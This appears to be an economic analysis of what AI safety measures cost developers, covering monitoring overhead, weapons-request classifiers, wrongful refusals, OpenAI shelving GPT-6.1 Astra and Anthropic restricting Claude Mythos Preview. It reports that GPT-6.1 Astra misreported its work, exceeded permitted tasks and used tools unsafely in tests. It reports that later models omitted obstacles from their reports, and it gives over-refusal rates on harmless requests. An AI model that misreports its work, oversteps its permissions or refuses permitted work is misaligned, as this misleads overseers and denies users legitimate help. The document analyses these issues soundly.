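The cost of this loss depends on whether the developer can get more compute. Consider a developer that pays $1 million a month for each of 120 units of compute, uses them all to serve customers and monitors all of that work at a 20 percent overhead. Each unit of useful compute earns $2 million in revenue and incurs $0.4 million in partners' fees and other costs that arise only from the sale, so the contribution margin is $1.6 million a unit. The $1 million for compute is not subtracted, because the developer owes it whether or not it makes the sale.

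In the first column of the table, the developer doesn't have enough capacity to serve everyone who wants to buy. In the second, it serves all of them and can rent more compute at the same price to keep doing so.

| Monthly result | Capacity-bound | Able to rent more |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for useful work | 100 units | 120 units |
| Compute for monitoring | 20 units | 24 units |
| Contribution margin | $160 million | $192 million |
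| Compute bill | $120 million | $144 million |
| Profit with monitoring | $40 million | $48 million |
| Profit without monitoring | $72 million | $72 million |
| Cost of monitoring | $32 million | $24 million |

The capacity-bound developer gives up 20 units of output at $1.6 million each, an opportunity cost of $32 million. If it charged its monitoring chips to safety at the price it paid for them, its accounts would show only $20 million. For the other developer, the accounting cost and the avoidable opportunity cost are both $24 million. If a developer had enough idle chips to run the monitoring, its opportunity cost would be close to zero.

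The $32 million estimate assumes that every customer is equally profitable. The cost would be lower if the developer turned away the least profitable customers first. Monitoring also reduces what a capacity-bound developer should pay for more chips. Each extra unit of useful work now needs 1.2 units of compute, so the shadow price of compute (the value of one more unit) falls from $1.6 million to $1.33 million, the same 16.7 percent drop as in output.

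In August, OpenAI's monitored workloads were mostly research, which earns no revenue directly. If OpenAI kept research at its previous speed by taking chips from customers, the cost was the contribution margin it lost on those customers. Otherwise, the cost was the value lost by slowing research, which is much harder to estimate. The Next Web reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

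### How quickly an overhead figure goes out of date

Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and other weapons became much cheaper to run within about a year. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version added 23.7 percent to inference compute and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. With fixed capacity, the extra compute alone would have cut output by 19.2 percent.

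These figures are now out of date. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the 2026 version would add about 1 percent overhead if the company applied it to requests for Claude Opus 4.0. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

The overhead rose and then fell across the successive designs that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares with the earlier system. In the table, the first column of figures follows from the paper's comparisons. The other two assume that the earlier system's overhead was 23.7 percent.

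| Design | Compute, earlier system = 100 | Implied overhead | Output lost at fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| First redesign | 150 | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| Second redesign | 28 | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The last overhead is close to Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent, which is some evidence that the comparisons are consistent. They can't be exact, because the tests used several models, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a large model's compute than to a small one's.

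The first redesign cost more because Anthropic wanted stronger protection, and an analyst who measured it then might have concluded that safety was getting more expensive. Much of the later saving came from ordinary engineering. Updating one of the filter's components cut costs to a third, and Anthropic then had that component check only about a tenth of traffic. A cheaper component, which checks all traffic, accounted for about 77 percent of the cost of the second redesign. The cost of such a filter therefore rises mainly in proportion to the developer's total traffic, even if few requests are dangerous.

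A developer that spends $100 million a month on inference would pay about $284 million a year at the 2025 overhead rate and $12 million at the 2026 rate. Using the older rate to budget for next year would overstate the cost more than twentyfold. The older rate still applies to the months when the old system was running, so a developer that switched systems halfway through the year would pay about $148 million for that year.

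An overhead figure also leaves out what the developer spent on reducing the overhead. Outside testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final version of Anthropic's filter, which is less than one person's working year, and the company's researchers presumably spent far longer designing it. These one-off costs are sunk, so they belong in an estimate of what the whole programme cost but not in a decision about whether to keep the filter running.

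A safeguard's total cost can rise even as its overhead falls if the developer applies it more widely. OpenAI's monitoring spread quickly after August. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*, which draws on OpenAI's 29 October post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), lists as monitored all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of the models that the company considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

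If a developer cuts its monitoring overhead from 20 to 5 percent but extends monitoring from workloads that use 10 units of compute to workloads that use 60, monitoring uses 3 units instead of 2. The August figure of 20 percent is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI's monitoring cost by the end of the year. The overhead may have been different on the added workloads, and the total also depends on how much compute those workloads used.

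### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Wrongly refused requests, unlike chips, have no market price, and the developer's accounts don't record them. Even counting them is difficult. A rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate across 5,000 conversations is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant.

How much a refusal costs the developer depends on what the user does next. Many users will rephrase the request and get an answer, so the developer pays for a little extra compute. A subscriber who gives up on one question still pays the fixed monthly fee, so the developer loses revenue only if the refusal contributes to a later cancellation. A business that pays for each request may send the refused one to a rival, or move its whole account.

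Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from customers who pay by use, with a contribution margin of $600 million, and wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of requests. If each wrongful refusal loses a sale of average value, the developer loses $300,000 of contribution margin a year. But suppose 20 research companies, each paying $2 million a year, send 4 percent of the requests and have 1 percent of those requests wrongly refused. They receive four-fifths of the wrongful refusals, while other customers have only about one request in 10,000 wrongly refused. If five of the 20 companies leave, the developer loses $6 million of contribution margin a year, twenty times the first estimate, even though the average rate of wrongful refusals is the same in both cases.

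Tests on specialist questions suggest that such concentration is realistic. The 2025 version of Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05 percent of those from GPQA, a set of much harder graduate-level questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* also found that larger filters generally made fewer such mistakes for the same level of protection. A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by spending more on compute, so counting only the compute cost could make the better filter look worse.

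*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how AI models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none. The task is close to the danger that the safeguards address, so these rates would greatly overstate how often the models refuse ordinary customers. They are more relevant to a biotechnology company choosing a supplier.

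Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused similar shares of the toxins, 82.8 and 76.4 percent, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Most of Sonnet 5's extra refusals of harmless sequences therefore added little or no caution about toxins. If the developer could avoid those refusals without weakening the safeguard, their cost comes from inefficiency rather than from the safeguard.

A developer can sometimes recover the margin it loses when a customer gives up on a model. A biologist who finds Sonnet 5 unusable might move to Opus 4.8. Anthropic would then lose only the difference in contribution margin, or gain if Opus earns more. Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence, but it is not a substitute if the customer needs a stronger model. A capacity-bound developer can also use a departing customer's chips to serve someone else. If customers waiting for capacity would replace the five research companies in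 the example and bring in $5 million of contribution margin a year, the companies' departure would cost $1 million a year instead of $6 million.

A developer could measure part of this effect with data it may already have. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05 percent from a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on real traffic without blocking anything. This identifies the customers whose requests would have been refused, but not how they would have reacted. The developer could track those accounts for three months, then do the same for accounts that receive refusals once the filter is active. If 4 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second cancelled, refusals would probably account for about 3 percentage points of the second group's cancellation rate, provided that the groups were otherwise similar and no rival had released a better model in between.

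The comparison needs many accounts, so it would work better for individual subscribers than for large companies. A developer with 20 major research customers can't learn much from cancellation rates. It would have to ask the customers that left why, and some may cite a refusal when the real reason was price.

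## GPT-6.1 Astra and the cost of holding back a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Calling off a launch adds almost no new expenses, and nearly all of the cost is the profit the developer would have made from sales. Filters and monitoring, by contrast, use chips that someone has to pay for.

### What OpenAI shelved and what it sold

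GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

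The Greek news site Reporter, also summarising the Journal, says that the model wrote better than earlier models and was better at finishing demanding tasks without human help. It adds that OpenAI had meant to launch the model within days or weeks. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorised behaviour.

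Some of these faults would have hurt sales as well as safety. A law firm that pays for a model to check 500 contracts doesn't want the model to report checking all of them when it skipped 40. A developer that cared only about profit might therefore have delayed the release too. If it would have spent three weeks on repairs, only the delay beyond those three weeks counts towards the avoidable cost of the safety decision.

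The next day, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. Businesses that use these models through the API pay by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The table gives list prices per million tokens and, in the last column, the cost of a job with one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

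| Model | Launch in 2026 | Input | Output | Price of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8 | $40 | $16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | $2 | $10 | $4 |

Only the extra sales that GPT-6.1 Sol made because GPT-6.1 Astra was missing reduce the cost of holding Astra back. OpenAI would probably have released Sol anyway, so most of its sales belong in the baseline.

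News reports disagree about whether OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or cancelled it. NPR reported a delay, while Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*, wrote that OpenAI cancelled the release. In mid-October OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was still holding back a next-generation model for more safety work, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. A month later customers got GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so to them the episode looked like a short delay followed by a different model.

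OpenAI says that the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives prices per token only 20 percent lower, so the new model must also use well under half as many tokens on that test. Safety changed less. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work. A model could evidently meet the standard that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market and still have some faults of the same general kind.

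### A two-month delay in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI. A developer holds back a new model for two months. The model would have brought in $1 billion a month, so a newspaper might report a loss of $2 billion.

Most of the new model's customers would still buy something without it, though. If 70 percent of the sales would have gone to the developer's older models, the developer loses only the other 30 percent, or $600 million of revenue. The customers who stay are inframarginal, meaning the delay doesn't change whether they buy, but the $2 billion estimate includes their spending as lost revenue.

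Serving the lost customers would also have cost money, so the developer loses only the contribution margin on those sales. At a margin of 80 percent, the loss is $480 million. The margin used must be the one on the sales lost to the delay, which may differ from the average over all sales. If the lost customers would mostly have been heavy users with a margin of 60 percent, the loss is $360 million.

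The $480 million figure is still based on the assumption that the freed chips have no better use. A developer short of chips can use them to serve waiting customers with older models. Suppose the chips earn about $1 billion a month that way and would earn 10 percent more running the new model. Nearly all of this revenue is inframarginal, because the developer earns it with or without the delay. The delay costs only the extra 10 percent, which is $100 million a month, or $200 million in all. There is no compute saving to subtract, because the developer runs the same chips in both cases.

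| Step | Loss over two months | Inframarginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue from the new model | $2 billion | Counts buyers who would have stayed with older models |
| Without the 70% of displaced sales | $600 million | Leaves those buyers out, but ignores the cost of serving the rest |
| At an 80% contribution margin | $480 million | Correct only if 80% is the margin on the lost sales |
| If the developer is capacity-bound | $200 million | Leaves out what the same chips earn anyway |

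The share of displaced sales affects the third estimate most. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share lowers the estimated loss by $160 million, from $800 million if half the sales are displaced to $160 million if 90 percent are.

The share was probably high for GPT-6.1 Astra. Its predecessor had been on the market only since early September and would have been the main alternative for anyone who wanted OpenAI's best model. Many buyers also pay a fixed fee. Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* reports that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could already use GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Codex. A subscriber pays the same amount while waiting six weeks for a better version, unless the wait leads them to cancel.

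The developer loses more if customers switch to one of its cheaper models. If $350 million of the $1.4 billion in displaced sales goes to a model at a fifth of the price, and customers use the same number of tokens, they pay only $70 million. With an 80 percent margin on both models, the total loss rises from $480 million to $704 million. But customers who are satisfied with the cheaper model might have chosen it even if the expensive one had been on sale, in which case the original forecast of $1 billion a month was too high.

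A developer could replace the assumed 70 percent with a measurement. When it launches a model, it can track each account's total spending as well as its spending on the new model. If a group of accounts spends $10 million on the new model and cuts its spending on older ones by $7 million, 70 percent of the new model's sales to that group replaced sales of older models. Many accounts would have increased their spending anyway, so the developer would need a comparison group, such as customers who get access a few weeks later. Choosing those customers at random would be best, since a company that lets its keenest customers in first will overestimate how much a new model adds.

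### Two formulas for a delay

Whether the next model is late as well makes a large difference. If the successor arrives on its original date, the delay removes months from the held model's life, and nothing replaces them:

**Cost = months lost × extra contribution margin per month**

"Extra" means beyond what older models would have earned. In the example, the new model adds $240 million a month, so a two-month delay costs $480 million.

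If every later model slips by the same amount, the developer still earns the whole stream of profit, only later:

**Cost = V × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^(d ÷ 12)) + market position lost**

V is the present value of the extra contribution margin from this model and its successors, r is the annual rate of return that investors require, and d is the delay in months. The first term is the interest lost by waiting, which is a cost of capital. This kind of cost nearly doubles the estimated cost of a new drug.

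Suppose new models would add $240 million a month in margin for five years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that margin is worth about $11.4 billion today, and delaying all of it by two months would cost about $180 million. The cost is well below two months of margin, $480 million, because the developer still gets all 60 months. Delay costs more in a fast-growing market because the developer stays two months behind that growth. If the margin instead grew by 3 percent a month, it would be worth about $29 billion today, and the same delay would cost about $460 million.

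The second term can easily exceed the first. If customers worth $50 million a month in contribution margin leave for a rival during the delay and stay away for a year, the developer loses another $600 million. The developer should count only customers who leave because of the delay, since some leave every month anyway.

The first formula also has to account for some months being more valuable than others, because customers need time to test a new model and move their work to it. Say that a model adds $100 million in margin in its first month on sale, then $200 million, $300 million and $400 million, after which a successor replaces it. If the model is released two months late and the successor still arrives on schedule, the model starts just as slowly and loses its two best months. It earns $300 million instead of $1 billion, a loss of $700 million. Estimates based on two months at the first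 month's margin ($200 million) or at the average margin ($500 million) would both be too low.

OpenAI's case fits the first formula better, at least in hindsight. A model launched in October would have been on sale for 17 to 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. At the illustrative $240 million a month, not releasing it cost OpenAI $134 million to $371 million. If OpenAI was capacity-bound and lost only $100 million a month, the range is $56 million to $155 million. Slow adoption would lower all four figures, because the model would still have been near the start of its adoption curve when GPT-6.2 Astra appeared.

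These ranges assume that GPT-6.2 Astra would have come out on 17 November even if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have brought that date forward by freeing engineers who would have supported the launch, or pushed it back if those engineers spent October on safety work. OpenAI also paused the training of its most advanced models in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Any delay to later models caused by the pause is a cost of the pause, and including it in the cost of the cancelled launch as well would count it twice.

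Friar's October remarks are some evidence that the hold didn't take much from other projects. She said that it wasn't a major shift of compute towards safety, and that OpenAI's total spending on compute was rising to support research and meet customer demand. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Chen's statement a month earlier that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved to safety, unless she meant only this model or doesn't consider 10 percent major.

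### Training costs already spent

By late September OpenAI had paid for most of GPT-6.1 Astra's training, and it could not get that money back by releasing the model. That spending is a sunk cost, so it isn't part of the cost of holding back the release.

The cost of shelving a trained model is the margin its release would have added. It excludes the training cost, which the developer has spent either way. For example, a developer might spend $500 million training a model that would add $300 million of contribution margin before its successor arrived. The developer ends up $200 million down if it releases the model and $500 million down if it shelves it, so shelving costs $300 million. It would be wrong to say that the decision cost $500 million, or $800 million by adding the training cost to the lost margin.

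The same holds for a standing policy of shelving models that fail a safety test. The developer would train the models with or without the policy, so the policy's cost is the margin lost on the models that fail, plus the cost of the tests and repairs. Training costs would matter only if the policy changed which models the developer trained.

Spending after the decision is different because the developer could have avoided it by releasing the model as it was. If the developer pays $40 million to retrain the model, the cost of holding back the release rises to $340 million.

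OpenAI still had the base model after it shelved the finished one. A base model is what a developer has after the first and usually largest stage of training, before later stages teach it to follow instructions, use tools and report on its work. The faults OpenAI described were in the model's behaviour, which the later stages shape most, so the company could redo those stages on the same base model without repeating the first. If GPT-6.2 Astra was built on that base model, customers were paying for much of the earlier work by November.

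Even if OpenAI never used the base model again, the model was worth what the company would have had to spend in October to get an equally good one, not what the original training cost. The replacement cost may have been lower, because prices had probably fallen and methods improved since the first training run.

### How long a lead lasts

A few weeks' delay matters more when rivals are close. Epoch AI found that the lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, changed hands about every seven weeks. With a lead that short, a two-week delay can take away two-sevenths of a model's time in front, and a model delayed by two months might never lead.

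If the lead is equally likely to change in any week and lasts seven weeks on average, the chance that it changes is about 25 percent during a two-week delay and about 71 percent during a two-month delay. Real launches are less random than this, since companies plan them months ahead and sometimes time them to respond to a competitor's launch.

Amodei made a similar point about Anthropic. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called a six-week postponement substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A developer that worried only about Chinese competitors could therefore accept a longer delay than one that worried about other US companies.

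Time at the top of an index is a poor proxy for sales, partly because indexes disagree about which model ranks first. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis's results for GPT-6 Astra at launch. The model scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate coding index, at about the same cost. Customers who run coding agents and those who want general help could both have found reasons to buy it or to wait.

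Price can also matter more than a model's rank. In September Friar said that cutting the price of Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, by 80 percent had helped increase its use roughly tenfold, according to CNA's *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*. Ten times the use at a fifth of the price means about twice the revenue, without any lead on a frontier index. The effect on profit is less clear, because serving ten times as many tokens takes far more compute, and a developer with no spare capacity has to take that compute from other customers.

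Contracts and habit also make customers slower to switch suppliers. A bank that has spent three months checking one supplier's model won't repeat the process because another supplier's model scores two points higher. Other customers use software that sends each request to the best model for the price, and they can switch in an afternoon. An estimate of the cost of a short delay should therefore start with the revenue from each group, which the developer can find in its sales records.

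### Whether slower releases hurt revenue

Two weeks before OpenAI shelved the model, Friar said slower releases wouldn't undermine the company's business or revenue growth. She argued in a CNBC interview on 15 September, reported by Hürriyet Daily News, that a "massive" amount of intelligence would still be "available in the world" even if development stopped that day.

The delay could be expensive even if her claim is true. Suppose a developer's revenue is $4 billion a month, and by December it would reach $4.8 billion a month with a new model or $4.5 billion without one. Revenue grows either way, but by December the delay costs the developer $300 million a month in sales. Her claim addresses investors' fear that growth will stop, but it doesn't give the cost of the delay.

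OpenAI's sales figures give the claim some support. CNA reports that OpenAI's revenue from businesses rose by 32 percent between June and July, fast enough that a missed launch could have little visible effect. But this growth depends partly on models the company had recently released, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen after a long gap between releases. A narrower problem with the CNBC quotation is that the intelligence "available in the world" includes rivals' models, so customers with plenty to choose from can buy from another company.

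Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down had unsettled some of the start-ups that buy from them. The worry makes sense, because a start-up that designed its product around a model expected in spring could run out of money if the model is delayed until autumn. But unsettled customers have not necessarily cancelled anything, and it is unclear how many start-ups "some" refers to. Start-ups also have a reason to complain in public, since a nervous supplier may offer a discount.

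Customers lost during a delay may be worth more than they currently spend. A start-up that pays $10,000 a month today might pay $500,000 a month in two years, so a developer that values it at today's bill will underestimate the loss. But most start-ups never grow that much, and multiplying every lost account's bill by 50 would be a worse error in the other direction. If both leading suppliers slow down, customers have fewer alternatives, so each supplier loses less than it would by slowing down alone.

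Friar had an incentive not to say that OpenAI's new caution threatened its sales, because the company was trying to raise money. It was in talks at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion and had postponed its stock-market listing to 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In the same remarks, she described the company's balance sheet as strong and its cash as plentiful, the Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported. Her public optimism in September may not have been her whole view. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026), citing The Information, reported in April that she questioned whether slowing revenue growth could support Altman's plan to spend some $600 billion on servers. That was a different question, however, and it came five months earlier, before the strong summer.

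Amodei had reasons both to emphasize the cost of delays and to play it down. He used the phrase "costly delays" in an essay asking for laws that would also bind his competitors, and a company is a more persuasive advocate for such laws if its own caution has cost it money. But he also headed a newly listed company, whose shareholders don't like hearing about costs. An admission is more credible when it hurts the speaker, but this one could also help him. The two executives' statements are compatible, because a delay can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars even while its revenue keeps growing.

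Share prices and valuations can't show how much the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI, because they fell across the AI industry. *OpenAI CFO直言* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 中财网, reported that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion by early December. Anthropic's market value had also fallen, from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion, as Scripps News reported during a wider sell-off in AI shares.

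In December, Friar told an audience in San Francisco that investors asked most about trust and how OpenAI would make money, and that the company would hold back models that weren't ready. If a reputation for holding back models wins contracts, those contracts reduce the cost of the delay. For example, a large customer that had been undecided might sign for $30 million a year after seeing OpenAI cancel a launch. OpenAI could look for such cases by asking new customers why they signed, preferably before its sales staff could influence their answers.

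## Claude Mythos Preview and the cost of limiting who may use a model

OpenAI did not sell GPT-6.1 Astra to anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic instead sold Claude Mythos Preview to some customers and refused others. By then it had stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, and it was suing the US Department of Defense in a dispute over how the military could use its models. In each case the cost depends on what the refused customers would have paid and what Anthropic did with the chips that would have served them.

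### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so on 7 April it limited the model to defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the terms. The company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic had no plans to sell Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to sell models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards.

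Anthropic did so nine weeks later, on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone at $10 and $50 per million tokens. When a filter detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

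General customers therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class. In November, customers still needed Anthropic's approval to use the model's full hacking or biology abilities, and the latest version cost $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The estimates below cover only the nine weeks.

In October Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Four months before 9 June is early February, and some partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so he may have counted from when Anthropic first had a working model. But some of that time would have gone to testing anyway, as any developer tests a model before selling it. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched in mid-March, its caution delayed general sales by about twelve weeks.

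### Lost volume, lost premium and lost customers

Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, grew 57 percent, from $30 billion by early April, as Fortune (2026) reported, to $47 billion in May, according to Particle News. The restriction may still have cost Anthropic revenue, because the right comparison is with growth if it had sold the model to everyone. Suppose the run rate would then have reached $50 billion, with the extra $3 billion building up evenly over nine weeks. Anthropic would have lost about $260 million of revenue over those weeks.

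Anthropic was also short of computing capacity and could use the chips for older models, but limiting access to Mythos Preview cost nothing only if the chips earned as much that way and Anthropic could not have rented more. Strong demand did lead it to add capacity, according to Particle News, which reports that it secured some from Amazon, Google and Broadcom and rented a large data centre linked to Elon Musk. With a better model to sell, it might have rented still more. If another $100 million of compute would have brought in $150 million after partners' fees, the lost sales cost Anthropic $50 million.

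The lost price premium is the extra revenue the same chips would have earned by running the better model. A rough estimate starts with Anthropic's revenue over the nine weeks. Averaging the two run rates gives $6.6 billion, and prorating second-quarter revenue to nine weeks gives $8 billion, so $7 billion is a reasonable middle figure. The table assumes partners' fees and marketing take 20 percent of any extra revenue. Its other percentages are illustrative.

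| Share of customer compute that Mythos would have used | Cost if it earned 10% more per chip | Cost if it earned 50% more per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $56 million | $280 million |
| 20% | $112 million | $560 million |
| 40% | $224 million | $1,120 million |

We can't tell from the published prices which column is closer. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5, but if it also needed two and a half times as much compute per token, it earned no more per chip. We also can't infer what thousands of ordinary businesses would have paid from a price set for about 50 organisations with urgent security work.

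To sell to more customers, a developer may also have to lower its price for everyone, including those who would have paid more. Suppose it can sell a million blocks of a million output tokens at $125 each, for $125 million. To sell four million blocks, it must charge $50, and revenue rises to $200 million. The three million extra blocks bring in $150 million, but the developer earns $75 less on each of the first million, so wider sales add only $75 million before the cost of serving them. A developer can avoid some of this loss by selling two versions at different prices.

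A premium lasts only until rivals release comparable models. In June Anthropic expected other developers to do so within six to twelve months, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about three months later, on 3 September. In Anthropic's own results, it scored higher than the newer Fable 5.1 on several tests of coding and scientific research. There were 149 days between 7 April and 3 September, so the nine weeks took up at least 42 percent of the time in which Anthropic could have sold such a model without an equal competitor.

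Lost customers are the hardest loss to estimate. If no rival had a better model in April or May, few buyers would have left Anthropic for one. Anthropic may still have lost customers who would have come for Mythos Preview but signed year-long contracts with rivals instead. While it was short of chips, other customers could take their place. Their absence would start to cost Anthropic money once it had spare capacity, and by then their contracts might have made switching harder.

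Anthropic's figures for existing customers don't rule out such losses. Financial Express reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that a fixed group of customers was spending nine times as much as a year before. A company could lose a tenth of its customers and still report that figure if, for example, 100 customers each spent $1 million one year and the 90 who stayed each spent $10 million the next. The figure also leaves out anyone who never signed up.

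### What a restricted release can earn

A restricted release can also bring in money. Participants may pay high prices, and a developer that shows restraint may win contracts from banks or governments. In mid-April the US government was preparing to give important federal agencies a version of Mythos, according to a Reuters report summarised in Suzuki Shoten's *Reading Anthropic's IPO Setup*. Income from such contracts reduces the cost of the restriction only if Anthropic wouldn't have earned it by selling the model to everyone.

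Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 15 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year, so serving $100 million of free usage might have cost only $15 million. But if paying customers were waiting for the same chips, the opportunity cost could have been as high as $80 million after partners' fees. Participants also may not have used the full $100 million, which was a maximum.

Staff are another cost. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before Fable 5's launch, the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards. Spending more on safeguards can still save money overall if it ends the restriction sooner.

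To combine these effects, an analyst can estimate profit under each kind of release and subtract. All the amounts below are invented.

| Effect on profit over nine weeks | General release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Extra margin from selling the model | $200 million | $30 million |
| Margin on contracts won through publicity or reputation | $10 million | $50 million |
| Free usage, valued at what the chips would have earned | 0 | −$50 million |
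| Donations | 0 | −$4 million |
| Other work given up by staff moved to safeguards | 0 | −$20 million |
| Expected loss from a government shutdown | −$30 million | 0 |
| Total | $180 million | $6 million |

Limiting who may use Claude Mythos Preview costs $174 million. The benefit to reputation reduces the cost by $40 million, not $50 million, because a general release would also have attracted some attention. The expected loss from a shutdown assumes a 20 percent chance that the government would have forced a generally released model off the market, which would have cost $150 million.

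This calculation doesn't require the analyst to know why the developer restricted the model. A contract worth $50 million adds the same amount to profit whether the developer wanted to prevent cyberattacks or get publicity. Motive matters only as evidence about the baseline. On the day of the April announcement, a commentator at BEP Research argued that hardware was the main reason for the restriction. If a chip shortage would have limited the extra margin from a general release to $60 million, the cost in the example falls from $174 million to $34 million.

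The hardware argument has some support. In June, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks because capacity was limited. But a developer short of chips can raise its price until demand matches supply, without choosing customers by name. Limited hardware also can't explain why Anthropic later sold Fable 5 to everyone but Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, since they are the same model. It may have affected the timing and scale of the April release, but safety better explains the choice of customers.

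### Fable 5's suspension as a natural experiment

On 12 June, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

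In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one thing and researchers compare the results as if they had run a trial. The cause of the suspension suits this method because the government didn't choose the date based on Fable 5's sales, whereas a developer deciding when to pause sales might choose a fortnight when they were slow.

However, the available data are too coarse to measure the suspension's effect on revenue. Anthropic publishes revenue by quarter, and in the second quarter it averaged about $127 million a day. If the suspension cut revenue by 5 percent for 18 days, the loss was $114 million, or 1 percent of the quarter's revenue. Revenue rose by about 145 percent that quarter, so a loss of that size can't be detected in the quarterly figures.

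Comparing quarters is a poor way to measure how Fable 5 affected sales. Revenue growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter, when Fable 5 was available for only a few days, to 47 percent in the third, when it was available throughout, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that Fable 5 hurt sales. thezvi lists other explanations, including disappointment with several of Anthropic's Opus models, competition from OpenAI, a seasonal dip, and trouble over Fable 5's data retention. The data retention trouble may itself be a cost of safety, because Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to detect misuse and some businesses don't let suppliers keep their data.

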